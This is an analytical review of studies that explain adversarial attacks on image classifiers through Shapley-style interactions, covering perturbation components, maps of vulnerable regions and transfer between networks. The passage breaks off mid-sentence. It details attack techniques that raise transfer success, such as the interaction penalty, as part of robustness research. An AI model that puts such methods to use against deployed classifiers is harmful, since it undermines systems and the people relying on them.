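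Part of this result follows from how the interactions are measured. At order 0.1n, about nine tenths of the image is masked, along with the perturbation on it, so the attack can hardly change the interaction. Ren and colleagues give nearly the same theoretical explanation, that high-order interactions depend on larger contexts, which carry more of the perturbation. But if that is the reason, the effect should rise with order for many perturbations, including ones that don't exploit anything global. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size at each order would help separate the effect of masking from anything specific to the attack.

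The size of the change also overstates how much high-order interactions affect the output. In Ren and colleagues' decomposition of the score, an order-m interaction has the weight (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)), which shrinks as m grows. They report each order's portion of the total change over eleven orders. For the normally trained ResNet-18, this portion is 0.003 at order 0.1n and 0.383 at order 0.95n, more than a hundred times as large. When these portions are multiplied by the weights for n = 256, high orders still contribute most, but the ratio falls to about seven and the contributions are nearly level between 0.7n and 0.9n.

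The comparison between networks is more convincing because the masking is the same for both. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the portion at order 0.95n was only 0.160, and the portion at 0.1n was 0.016. With the weights applied, the largest contributions come from orders around 0.4n to 0.5n. Attacks on the two networks therefore change different orders. To explain this, Ren and colleagues measure how consistently a pair of regions interacts, dividing the absolute value of the average surplus by the average absolute surplus. A pair that always helps the true class, whatever else is visible, scores 1. Adversarially trained networks scored higher, especially at low orders, so their small local features may be harder for an attacker to recombine into another class.

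A further experiment removed random pixels from successful adversarial examples and filled the gaps from their surroundings, on the theory that this deletes the highest-order interactions. With 20% of the pixels removed, the normally trained ResNet-18 classified 35.55% of the images correctly again. Masking a single square covering a quarter of the image corrected 7.12%. But the experiment doesn't isolate interactions of any order, because removing random pixels also removes parts of the perturbation all over the image. The researchers had stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so the images lay just beyond the decision boundary, where losing a little of the perturbation can be enough to restore the correct class.

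### Grouping pixels into components

Pairwise interaction indices do not show whether a perturbation divides into natural groups of pixels. In a 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues look for such groups, called perturbation components, in which pixels interact strongly with each other and weakly with pixels in other components. The players are perturbation units, and the score is the logit of the target class minus the logit of the true class.

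For a group G, they merge the members into one player and compare its Shapley value φ′_G, in the game with n − |G| + 1 players, with the members' original values:

$$I[G] = \phi'_G - \sum_{i \in G}\phi_i$$

They interpret a positive value as cooperation, a negative value as conflict, and the absolute value as the strength of the interaction. The clustering works as follows:

1. Treat each block of 4 × 4 pixels as one unit.
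2. Form candidate groups of four neighbouring units and estimate I[G] for each.
3. Merge the groups with the largest absolute values. The threshold lets through a fifth of the candidates in the first round and half in later rounds.
4. Repeat with the merged groups as units, until each component has a size of 64.

They applied this to L2 attacks on three ResNets, trained normally or adversarially. They took images from Pascal VOC (photographs of everyday objects) and CUB200-2011 (photographs of birds) and cropped them to the object. They counted a component as foreground if most of its pixels lay on the object. To see what a component did, they removed it from the full perturbation and checked whether the logit of the true class or the target class changed more.

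| Network and images | Mainly in the foreground: normal → adversarial training | Mainly lowering the true class: normal → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Pascal VOC | 55.6% → 90.4% | 34.9% → 55.3% |
| ResNet-34, Pascal VOC | 66.2% → 85.7% | 43.8% → 63.1% |
| ResNet-50, Pascal VOC | 60.8% → 89.2% | 31.6% → 48.2% |
| ResNet-18, CUB200-2011 | 63.8% → 80.8% | 62.8% → 77.9% |
| ResNet-34, CUB200-2011 | 69.0% → 78.6% | 44.0% → 68.4% |
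| ResNet-50, CUB200-2011 | 62.6% → 84.9% | 58.2% → 82.8% |

Adversarial training raised both percentages in all six comparisons. The components did not match visual concepts. On a photograph of a girl, for example, one component covered her neck, her hair and other areas with no obvious connection.

### What the group measure detects

Calculations on small games with known answers suggest that I[G] doesn't find units that work together. These calculations are not in Wang and colleagues' paper, but they use only its definition of I[G].

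If two units raise the score by 1 together and do nothing separately, they are purely cooperative, but I[G] = 0. Merged, they are the only player and get 1. As separate players they get ½ each, which also adds up to 1. If three units raise the score by 1 only when all three are present, each gets 1/3. Merging two of them leaves two players, who get ½ each, so I[G] for the merged pair is ½ − 2/3 = −1/6, which the paper would interpret as conflict.

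| Game | Interaction index of units 1 and 2 | I[G] for G = {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, both necessary | 1 | 0 |
| Three units, all necessary | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Three units, any one sufficient | −1/2 | −1/6 |
| Three units, any two sufficient | 0 | 1/3 |

The group measure gives the same value to three units that all depend on one another and to three that are completely redundant, whereas the interaction index distinguishes the two cases. This is because the two papers define the values of individual units differently. For the index, Wang and colleagues compute each unit's value in a game without the other unit, so it includes nothing the pair achieves jointly. The group measure uses its members' values from the full game, where each value already includes part of the joint effect. Subtracting these values removes the joint effect that the measure is meant to capture.

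A general formula follows from the simple games in the uniqueness proof, in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains all of some set T. Let T have t units, k of which belong to G, with k at least 1. The members of G get k/t between them. After the merger, T has t − k + 1 players, and the merged one gets 1/(t − k + 1). The difference is

$$\frac{1}{t-k+1} - \frac{k}{t} = -\frac{(k-1)(t-k)}{t\,(t-k+1)}.$$

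This is zero if k = 1 or k = t, so joint effects entirely inside the group don't contribute, and neither do joint effects of only two units. Only joint effects that involve at least two units in the group and at least one outside it contribute, with the opposite sign. I[G] is therefore zero for every group if the score is quadratic. In the three-pixel example, pixels 1 and 3 have an index of 2, but their share when merged is 3.5, the sum of their separate shares.

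I[G] measures how much a group gains from or loses to the outsiders by acting as one player. If all three units are necessary, two of them lose by merging, because they then count as one indispensable player instead of two. If any two are sufficient, a pair gains by merging, because the third unit becomes superfluous. This is a sensible thing to measure in bargaining, but it has little to do with whether pixels form a pattern together.

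In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, a later paper from Quanshi Zhang's research group, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) address the mismatch between a group's value and its members' values. They call it a conflict of attributions and accept it as unavoidable. They give a group a share of each joint effect that involves all of its members, in proportion to the group's size, instead of using the merged player's Shapley value. The group gets nothing from effects that involve only some of its members. One of their measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, compares the strength of the effects that involve all of the group's members with the strength of all effects that involve any of them.

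In the three-pixel example, with the joint effects defined as in the uniqueness proof, this measure gives 0.44 for pixels 1 and 3, 0.33 for pixels 2 and 3, and 0 for pixels 1 and 2. That is a far better basis for clustering than three zeros. When Zheng and colleagues trained networks on functions with known joint effects, the measure averaged 0.948 for groups that always acted as a unit and 0.013 for groups that never did. However, the measure takes a lot of computation because it requires the effect of every subset. Zheng and colleagues used ten words per sentence in their language experiments, whereas the clustering above starts from thousands of blocks.

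### What the sub-unit estimate adds

Wang and colleagues estimated I[G] with the sub-unit scheme, which splits each pixel's change into K equal steps and replaces each step's contribution with a slope. A merged group is split the same way, with each step containing 1/K of every member's change. As K grows, each pixel's share approaches its path integral, and the group's share approaches the sum of its members' path integrals. The estimate of I[G] therefore tends to zero for every group and every smooth score.

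Suppose the score is abc and an attack raises all three variables from 0 to 1. By symmetry, a and b each have a share of 1/3 for any K. Merging them into a single variable u turns the score into u²c. With exact contributions, the share of u is 2/3 − 1/(6K), as calculated earlier for a²b. So I[G] = −1/(6K), which is −0.167 for K = 1 but only −0.002 for K = 100. With slopes instead of exact contributions, I[G] is −2/(3K), four times as large.

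The slopes are accurate only when K is large, and the paper's derivation assumes that it is. The measure therefore gets closer to zero as the approximation improves. Neither the published paper nor its supplement states the value of K, so it is unclear how close to zero the measure came in the experiments.

Oddly, the approximation error may rescue some of the clustering. A slope misses the curvature within one step. For a merged group, the curvature within a step includes the joint effects of its members, while for separate pixels it does not. If the score is quadratic and sampling error is negligible, the estimate works out to

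$$I_{\text{est}}[G] = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq G}\delta_i H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

This is the sum of the pairwise interactions within the group, divided by K and with the wrong sign. Neither flaw would change the ranking of the candidates, because the clustering uses absolute values and the same K throughout. Under these assumptions, the clustering would merge blocks that interact strongly, but it would miss groups whose positive and negative interactions cancel.

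This could fail because of how Wang and colleagues stabilized the results. When they valued a merged candidate, they kept the nearest neighbours of its members always present, which credits the candidate with all of its joint effects with those neighbours instead of half. The paper describes this rule only for candidates. If the members' own values came from ordinary sampling, half of the candidate's joint effect with those neighbours remains in the estimate. That part does not shrink as K grows, so it could easily outweigh the term above, and the clusters would then reflect interactions across their borders.

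### Evidence that survives

The result about lowering the true class depends least on the group measure, because removing a piece of the perturbation and observing the logits is meaningful for any piece. However, Wang and colleagues compare absolute changes, so a component that raises the true logit counts as lowering it if it changes the true logit more than the target logit. Using signed changes would fix this. Repeating the test on random groups of neighbouring blocks would show whether the choice of components matters.

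The rise in the foreground result from 55.6% to 90.4% probably reflects a real difference between the two kinds of network, because groups chosen at random would fall on the object about equally often for both, as long as the images are the same. But the difference may not be in cooperation. An L2 attack makes larger changes where the loss is more sensitive, and any measure that grows with the size of the changes will be higher there. If attacks on adversarially trained networks concentrate on the object, components chosen by the size of the perturbation alone might show the same rise.

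The mismatch between the groups and visual concepts doesn't justify any conclusion about how networks process images. The blocks on the girl's neck and hair may have been grouped together because they interact with each other, because they interact with surrounding blocks, or because of sampling error.

A simpler measure would avoid most of these doubts. It takes the effect of applying a group of four blocks to the clean image and subtracts the effects of applying each block alone. For a quadratic score, the difference equals the sum of the blocks' pairwise interactions, with the right sign and no dependence on K. A 224 × 224 image has 3,136 blocks, so scoring each block and one division into 784 groups takes 3,920 model runs. Doing the same near the attacked image, by removing blocks instead of adding them, would show whether the blocks in each group still interact when the rest of the attack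 is present.

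## Which regions make an attack cheap

The games above divide the effect of one finished attack. The other game in Wang and colleagues' 2021 paper uses a new attack for each coalition to show which part of an image to protect. Its players are the 64 regions of an 8 × 8 grid over the image, and a coalition's score is the size of the perturbation an attack needs when it may change only the regions in that coalition.

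### A new attack for every coalition

For each coalition S, a mask has the value 1 at every pixel that the attacker may change (the open pixels) and 0 at all others. The attack multiplies its perturbation by this mask throughout the search, so the closed pixels keep their clean values while the open ones adapt to the restriction. If t is the target class, the ideal score is the cost

$$c(S) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n, \quad x+\delta \text{ classified as } t.$$

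Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a large network, so in practice c(S) is the size of the perturbation the attack finds. Even with this approximation, one random order of 64 regions takes 65 attacks. At 1,000 steps per attack, a common number according to *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), that means 65,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 65 forward passes when the perturbation is fixed.

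Wang and colleagues compute the Shapley values of c, so a region that lowers c should get a negative share, but their maps show such regions as positive. From here on, the score is the reduction c(∅) − c(S), which gives these regions positive shares.

If the attack always found the exact minimum cost, no region could have a negative share under this convention. Access to another region never raises the minimum, because the attacker can leave that region unchanged. Yet some regions in the published maps are blue, which according to the caption means they raise the cost of the attack. These negative shares must come from errors, either because the attack missed a lower-cost perturbation or because the sampling was noisy. In the fixed-perturbation game, negative shares need not be errors.

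### Two regions in opposite orders

This invented example shows how the two games can give different results. An attack has to raise the margin by 4, and its size is the largest change it makes anywhere, in units of 1/255. In region A, the first unit of change adds 3 to the margin, but each further unit adds 0.25. In region B, every unit adds 1. The smallest successful attack changes both regions by one unit, since 3 + 1 = 4.

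If only region A is open, the attacker has to change it by 5 units. If only region B is open, 4 units are enough. If neither is open, we set the required change to 8 units.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the finished attack's effect on the margin | 3 | 1 |
| Cost if only this region is open | 5 | 4 |
| Share of the saving in cost | 3 | 4 |

Region A accounts for three quarters of the loss increase in the finished attack, but region B contributes more to reducing the attack cost. Protecting A raises that cost from 1 to 4, while protecting B raises it to 5. A defender who relied on the first row would therefore protect A, even though protecting B makes the attack harder.

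This reversal requires a nonlinear model (or pixels that reach the limit of their range). Suppose the margin between two fixed classes is linear and has to rise by m, and let wᵢ be the list of weights in region i. The cheapest attacks then have the costs

$$c_2(S) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S}\|w_i\|_2^2}}, \qquad c_\infty(S) = \frac{m}{\sum_{i \in S}\|w_i\|_1}.$$

In the fixed-perturbation game, each region's share is proportional to ‖wᵢ‖₂² for the attack with the smallest L2 norm and to ‖wᵢ‖₁ for the attack with the smallest L-infinity norm. Both games therefore rank the regions by the same measure of sensitivity, which may be why Wang and colleagues' maps from the two games mostly agree.

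For a defender who can protect only one region, the direct measure is how much larger the perturbation must be when that region alone is closed. Measuring this for the whole grid takes 65 attacks. Neither kind of share quite captures it. Wang and colleagues illustrate their maps with this case, saying that closing a bird's head and neck would force much larger changes elsewhere. But the Shapley value also averages over coalitions in which many other regions are closed, so a region can have a high share even though the attacker could easily do without it.

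### The border around the image

If the attacker can't change any region of the image, there is no attack and no cost to measure. To solve this, Wang and colleagues make the image a sixth wider and taller and let the attacker change the added border.

The empty coalition alone would not require a border. Its value enters every region's share with the same weight, 1/64, so any constant would give the same differences between regions. Small coalitions are a bigger problem, because attacks on small areas often fail. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) attacked 50 images through masks of different sizes. PGD with a fixed limit succeeded on all of them when it could change every pixel, but on only 36% when it could change a quarter of the pixels. Coalitions with fewer than 16 of the 64 regions receive a quarter of the weight in each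 region's Shapley value.

Keeping the border open in every coalition makes such failures less likely. Wang and colleagues presumably did this, although their formula for the mask, read literally, closes the border as soon as one region opens.

But the border itself affects the classifier. Its area is 36% of the original image's, equal to 23 regions. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018), adding a frame only four pixels wide around unchanged ImageNet pictures lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 0.1%. The frame could take any colours, so this doesn't show that a border attack works with a small norm. But even a plain black frame lowered the accuracy to 72.34%, so adding a border also changes the classifier's response to the clean image.

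Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial Examples*, compared perturbing a central square with perturbing an outer frame of the same area, 17% of the image. Attacks made on a ResNet-50 that also fooled a VGG-16 had an average L2 norm of 2.79 when confined to the square and 4.32 when confined to the frame. Perturbing edge pixels is therefore less effective, but still useful to an attacker.

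If the border stays open to the attacker, each region's share measures what the region adds to an attack that can already perturb the border. A region that gives the attacker much the same opportunities as the border therefore gets too little credit. Wang and colleagues call their maps insensitive to the border's width, but they report in the supplement that different widths gave different attributions, though these differences were smaller than those between the attributions and the perturbation's magnitude.

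The inverse cost 1/c(S), which Wang and colleagues do not consider, would avoid the border altogether because it is already zero when no attack is possible. As the formula above shows, it is also additive for L-infinity attacks on a linear model, so each region's share is its own inverse cost. For L2 attacks on a linear model, 1/c(S)² is additive.

### Comparing L2 and L-infinity attacks

Wang and colleagues computed maps for three older image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) on Pascal VOC, CUB200-2011, Stanford Dogs and the face dataset CelebA. All attacks were targeted. The L2 attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for missing the target class. The L-infinity attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small steps of the fast gradient sign method.

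To compare two maps, they rescale each one so that its lowest region is 0 and its highest is 1. They then take the smaller and the larger of the two maps' values in each region. The overlap is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones, so identical maps score 1. They also compare the magnitudes of the two perturbations region by region. Each cell below gives the overlap of the attributions, then the overlap of the magnitudes.

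| Network | CelebA | CUB200-2011 | Pascal VOC | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.53 | 0.74, 0.58 | 0.74, 0.57 |
| VGG-16 | 0.72, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.54 | 0.69, 0.47 | 0.74, 0.49 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.76, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.55 | 0.72, 0.54 | 0.71, 0.55 |

The attributions overlap more in all twelve comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two attacks depend on similar regions even though the perturbations look different.

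Each number is a mean over only 10 samples, but eleven of the twelve gaps are more than three standard errors, calculated from the published standard deviations by treating the two measurements as independent. The exception is AlexNet on CelebA, with a gap of 0.08 and a standard error of about 0.05. Ten samples are still too few to represent a dataset. The main weakness, though, is that the target was always the same class for three of the datasets. The Pascal VOC maps show where it is easy to change a picture so that the network classifies it as a bird, and these may not be the regions where the network is vulnerable in general.

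The lack of a chance baseline is a more serious omission. Two unrelated maps have an expected overlap of about 0.5 if their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 0.6 if their 64 values follow a bell curve. An overlap of 0.7 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and the magnitudes may be no more similar than chance. Maps of different images may also resemble one another because the cropped images all have the object in the middle. Comparing the L2 map of one image with the L-infinity map of another would show how much of the overlap comes from this centering.

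The overlap also depends on the sign convention. Suppose each map has one important region, and it is a different region in each map. If important regions have the value 1 and all others 0, the overlap is 0. With the signs reversed, as in the paper's formula for the shares, 62 of the 64 regions have the value 1 in both maps and the overlap is 0.97. Wang and colleagues do not say which sign they used.

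The magnitudes overlap little partly because the magnitude of an L-infinity perturbation varies little between regions, and the rescaling stretches these small differences to the full range from 0 to 1. The similar attributions are also unsurprising, because in the linear model the size of the perturbation an attack needs depends on how sensitive each region is under either norm, measured by squared weights for L2 and by absolute weights for L-infinity. The result is good evidence that the magnitude of an L-infinity perturbation is a poor guide to vulnerable regions, but weak evidence for any broader claim.

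### Dependence on the attack algorithm

If an attack always overestimates the minimum perturbation size by 10%, every region's share rises by 10% and their relative sizes stay the same. Uneven errors do more damage because opening a single region changes the minimum so little. In a linear model with 64 equally sensitive regions and no border, opening the 33rd region lowers the minimum L2 norm by only 1.5%.

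Actual errors can be far larger. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by how close their perturbations come to the smallest found by any tested attack, with 100% for a perfect match. Two implementations of the same L-infinity attack, APGD, scored 97% and 39.1% on ImageNet. BIM works within a fixed limit on perturbation size, and one implementation reached 98% only with an added search for the smallest limit at which it succeeded. The search doubles the limit after a failure, halves it after a success, and then narrows the range between the two. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a minimum from BIM. Carlini and Wagner's attack was not among the five best L2 attacks on either of the benchmark's datasets.

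Other masked attacks show the same problem. In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiments, 43% of the attacks confined to part of the image had a smaller L-infinity norm than the unrestricted attack on the same image. This would be impossible if the attack minimized that norm exactly, but it took fixed-size steps and did not minimize any norm. Reddy and Gujral found that the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 82% to 88% when they prevented it from changing a quarter of the pixels.

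Part of this problem has a simple fix. A perturbation that works for a small coalition is also allowed for every larger coalition that contains it. So when opening the regions in a random order, one can keep the smallest successful perturbation found so far and start the next attack from it. The recorded perturbation size then never increases along the order, which rules out negative contributions with almost no extra computation.

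### Other ways to measure vulnerable regions

A year before Wang and colleagues' paper, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, scored sets of features by the same minimum norm, but to explain predictions rather than attacks. Instead of the Shapley value they used the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with every coalition equally likely. Its shares need not add up to the total, but it gives almost no weight to the small coalitions in which attacks tend to fail, because most coalitions drawn from 64 regions contain about half of them.

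Hsieh and colleagues selected features step by step, recomputing these values as they went, and tested the ranking on 100 random examples per dataset. In one test, they prevented the attack from changing the highest-ranked features and measured the norm it then needed, summarized as the area under a curve. Higher scores were better, and on ImageNet their method scored 31.62, compared with 27.13 for a ranking by the plain gradient and 17.98 for a random ranking. In the opposite test, the attack could change only the highest-ranked features, so lower scores were better. Their method scored 43.97, the gradient 45.53 and the random ranking 56.11. The small improvement over the gradient in this second test took a great deal of computation, because their method runs repeated attacks while a gradient takes one backward pass.

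Since attacks give only upper bounds on the minimum distance, some researchers use verification, which proves that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) combines verification with a binary search to find the minimum distance for a chosen set of variables. Hsieh and colleagues decided against verification for their experiments because they considered it too slow and often much less precise than attacks.

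Most later maps of vulnerability test one place at a time. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) perturbs single patches and acknowledges that this ignores their combined effects. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved ready-made patches across ImageNet images without adapting them to each position. Targeting the object helped only a little, at least with large visible patches. A 50 × 50 patch placed on the object, as located by a segmentation model, fooled a ResNet-50 on 46% of images, compared with 39% for random positions.

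A ranking of regions may also hold only for perturbations of a certain size. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports that the ranking of image features by robustness depended on how large a change was permitted. The ranking also depends on size in the two-region example, where region A alone raises the margin more than region B alone for changes of up to about 3.7 units, and less for larger changes.

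## Interactions and transfer between models

An attacker often cannot compute gradients for the network they want to fool, the target. They can instead attack a network of their own, the source, and submit the result to the target. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020 that perturbations transfer less well when their units interact more strongly. Zhang and colleagues went further in 2022, calling the reduction of interactions "the essential reason" why a dozen known techniques improve transfer. In both papers, the hypothesis is about the signed mean interaction over all pairs of units, so a strongly negative mean counts as low.

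The hypothesis combines two findings. Earlier work found that multi-step attacks fool the source model more reliably than one-step attacks but transfer less well. The group then proved, under certain assumptions, that multi-step attacks also produce larger interactions.

The difference in transfer still appears in a recent benchmark from a different group, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It used a ResNet-50 as the source model, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The fast gradient sign method fooled the source on 49.2% of images, and its ten-step version on 99.6%. Against VGG-16, the one-step attack succeeded on 54.6% and the ten-step attack on only 36.5%. But ten steps with momentum, where each step follows a running total of past gradients, succeeded on 57.9%, so taking many steps does not by itself make an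 attack transfer poorly.

### Why extra steps add interaction

The 2020 proof leaves out the sign function and the projection, so each step simply adds α times the current gradient. Close to the clean image, the gradient at x + δ is g + Hδ. Step t therefore adds α(I + αH)ᵗ⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix, and m steps add up to

$$\delta_{\text{multi}} = \alpha m\,g + \frac{\alpha^2 m(m-1)}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

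A single step of size αm gives only the first term. For a quadratic loss, the interactions of all ordered pairs sum to δᵀHδ, if each pixel's own curvature term Hᵢᵢδᵢ² is included. The difference between the two attacks is then

$$\delta_{\text{multi}}^T H \delta_{\text{multi}} - \delta_{\text{one}}^T H \delta_{\text{one}} \approx \alpha^3 m^2 (m-1)\,\|Hg\|^2,$$

which is never negative. Wang and colleagues checked on CIFAR-10 networks that the pixels' own terms were small enough to ignore.

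The weak step in the proof is dropping the terms with H² and higher powers, written as dots, because the entries of H are far smaller than 1. The powers of a matrix with small entries can have larger entries. Suppose all entries are 0.001 and there are 3,072 dimensions, as for a CIFAR-10 image. Each entry of H² is a sum of 3,072 products and comes to 0.0031, and each entry of H³ is 0.0094. The powers grow because this matrix has an eigenvalue of about 3.07. If the entries had the same size but random signs, the largest eigenvalue would be only about 0.11. The paper's histogram of the entries therefore cannot establish whether the dropped terms are small. They are small if the total step αm times the largest eigenvalue is small.

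### The solution along the eigenvectors

Zhang and colleagues avoid this truncation. They write the gradient as a sum of components γᵢvᵢ along the eigenvectors of H, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let the steps become infinitely small while their total β = αm stays fixed. The result is

$$\delta = \sum_i D_i\,\gamma_i v_i, \qquad D_i = \frac{e^{\beta\lambda_i}-1}{\lambda_i},$$

with Dᵢ = β where λᵢ is zero. A single step multiplies every component by β. With β = 1, many small steps multiply a component with eigenvalue 0 by 1 and a component with eigenvalue 3 by 6.4. The extra steps turn the perturbation towards the directions in which the loss curves upwards most, and this increases δᵀHδ.

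In the three-pixel example, pixel 3, which PGD changes and the fast gradient sign method does not, adds interactions of 2 and −1.

The solution still requires a quadratic loss and ignores the sign function, which L-infinity attacks use at every step. With the same β, the multi-step perturbation is also longer if the eigenvalues are positive, and longer perturbations have larger interactions anyway. Comparing perturbations of equal length is more informative, but Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot fully prove the result for that case.

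A short argument that is not in the paper closes this gap. If each eigenvector has weight γᵢ²/Σγⱼ², the claim at equal length is that the weighted mean of λᵢDᵢ² is at least the weighted mean of λᵢ times the weighted mean of Dᵢ². This follows from the weighted form of Chebyshev's sum inequality, because Dᵢ is positive and increases with λᵢ. The argument works for any quadratic loss, since the eigenvalues may have any sign.

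But δᵀHδ also includes each unit's own curvature, which is not interaction and can reverse the result. In an example with a gradient of (1, 1) and β = 2, two pixels have own curvatures of 0.1 and 1 and a joint entry H₁₂ of 0.1. Many small steps produce the perturbation (2.71, 6.90), while one step of the same length produces (5.24, 5.24). The total δᵀHδ is 52.0 for many steps and 35.7 for one, but the interaction between the pixels is 1.87 for many steps and 2.74 for one. This happens because many steps concentrate the perturbation on the second pixel, which has the larger curvature of its own.

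A single pixel's own term may be negligible in a large image, but the published measurements use 256 regions, and a region's own term contains every interaction among its pixels. According to both papers, neighbouring units interact much more strongly than distant ones, so the measurements probably miss many of the strongest interactions.

Wang and colleagues also tested the claim directly on ImageNet images. With perturbations of matched size, multi-step attacks had larger mean interactions than one-step attacks, as the theory predicts. Multi-step attacks also had larger interactions than Gaussian noise, which is a weak attack on any network. Low interaction is therefore not enough for transfer, and the hypothesis makes sense only for perturbations that already work on the source model.

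### Why interaction might hurt transfer

The usual explanation is overfitting: units that cooperate closely exploit details of the source that the target does not share. The eigenvector solution makes it possible to see what this requires. (The next calculation is not in either paper.)

Suppose the source's gradient has equal components along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 3 and 0, and β is 1. After scaling to length one, a single step gives components of 0.71 and 0.71, and many small steps give 0.99 and 0.16. If the target's gradient points along the flat direction (eigenvalue 0), the multi-step perturbation raises the target's loss by less than a quarter as much as the one-step perturbation, to first order. If the target's gradient points along the curved direction (eigenvalue 3), the multi-step perturbation raises the loss by 40% more, even though δᵀHδ has almost doubled. Interaction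 therefore hurts transfer only when the source's curved directions are specific to the source. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work that lists gradient alignment, or how similarly the two networks' gradients point, among the factors that influence transfer, and in this example alignment determines which perturbation transfers better.

Zhang and colleagues instead explain transfer by how the source model distributes probability over the incorrect classes. Suppose the source classifies an image as "cat" and gives nearly all the remaining probability to "dog". The attack then pushes the image towards "dog", and much of that change is wasted on a target whose second most likely class is "horse". If the source spreads the remaining probability over several classes, the attack mainly weakens "cat", which should work on any network.

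A one-step attack provably has smaller interactions when the wrong-class probabilities are more balanced. The theorem compares two networks that give the true class the same probability, at least one half. It assumes that no ReLU unit switches on or off and that the logits' gradients are perpendicular and equally long. For example, suppose the true class has a probability of 0.6. If one wrong class has the other 0.4, the proof's formula gives an interaction of 0.154, in units that depend on the step size and the gradients. If two wrong classes have 0.2 each, it gives 0.086, which is 44% smaller. Part of this drop occurs because the balanced network's gradient is shorter, which makes its perturbation shorter too. With perturbations of equal length, the drop is 25%.

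The step from balanced predictions to better transfer is plausible, but it rests on two assumptions about how networks differ and has not been proved. It also weakens the claim that interactions are the essential reason for transfer. If balanced predictions cause both small interactions and good transfer, then the small interactions are a side effect, and the argument doesn't show whether reducing them by other means would improve transfer.

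### The measured correlation

To test the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues attacked two ResNets and two DenseNets and transferred each perturbation to the networks of the other family, giving eight source-target pairs. The attack maximized the loss minus a penalty c‖δ‖ₚᵖ on the size of the perturbation. They varied c, set p to 2 or 5, and stopped every attack when the perturbation reached the same Euclidean length. The mean interaction on the source network correlated negatively with the rise in the target network's margin.

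Each point in the plots is an average over all test images for one setting of c and p, and the 2022 version used 50 images. The plots therefore compare attack settings, not individual perturbations. Averages can fall close to a line even if the interaction predicts transfer poorly for individual images. The settings also affect more than the interactions. With p = 5, for instance, the penalty falls mainly on the largest changes, which spreads the perturbation more evenly, and that could itself affect transfer.

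The 2020 paper also reports mean interactions for PGD, the skip gradient method (SGM) and the variance-reduced attack (VR). SGM relies more on the gradient through a ResNet's shortcut connections, and VR averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Each cell in the table below gives the mean interaction and then the success rate, averaged here over the six or seven targets that the paper lists for each source.

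| Source | PGD | SGM | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422, 43.7% | −0.012, 74.1% | 0.097, 70.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926, 39.3% | 0.037, 72.3% | 0.270, 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909, 52.8% | 0.395, 77.2% | 0.242, 82.6% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784, 51.3% | 0.308, 79.3% | 0.137, 80.1% |

For every source model, PGD has the largest interactions and transfers worst. Between SGM and VR, the attack with smaller interactions transfers better from three of the four source models. From the fourth, ResNet-152, the two transfer equally well, although VR's interactions are seven times as large as SGM's.

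Comparisons between source models support the hypothesis less well. SGM on DenseNet-121 and PGD on ResNet-34 have nearly the same mean interaction, but against the same seven target models, SGM succeeds on 77.2% of images and PGD on 43.7%. At best, the mean interaction can rank attacks that use the same source model.

### Penalizing interactions

A correlation across attacks leaves open what would happen if someone changed the interactions deliberately. Wang and colleagues tried this with an attack that maximizes

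$$L(x+\delta) - \lambda\,\bar{I},$$

where Ī is the mean interaction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call it the interaction-reduced attack. To save computation, they estimated the penalty from random sets B of 32 of the 256 regions, averaging

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus B) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

over 32 such sets. All attacks used 100 steps and an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The table shows some of the largest gains, along with the cases where the penalty hurt an attack on an unfamiliar target.

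| Source and target | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 to Inception-V4 | 37.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-152 | 59.6% | 85.1% |
| ResNet-34 to an adversarially trained Inception-V3 | 9.8% | 29.8% |
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, with SGM | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| DenseNet-201 to ResNet-152, with SGM | 93.5% | 91.1% |
| Three networks together to DenseNet-201 | 96.8% | 94.0% |

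The penalty helped in most cases, often by more than 10 percentage points. In the table, it hurt only where the attack already succeeded on more than 90% of images. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments with several starting perturbations or grids and got similar numbers, with 36.5% and 63.7% for the first row and 98.0% and 94.3% for the fourth.

Most of these success rates are somewhat optimistic because, for each image, the researchers used the step at which the attack had fooled the target most often on the other images. Someone attacking an unknown model could not do this. The researchers did it for every method, so it does not obviously favour the penalty.

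Does the penalty work because it lowers interactions? Written out, the objective is

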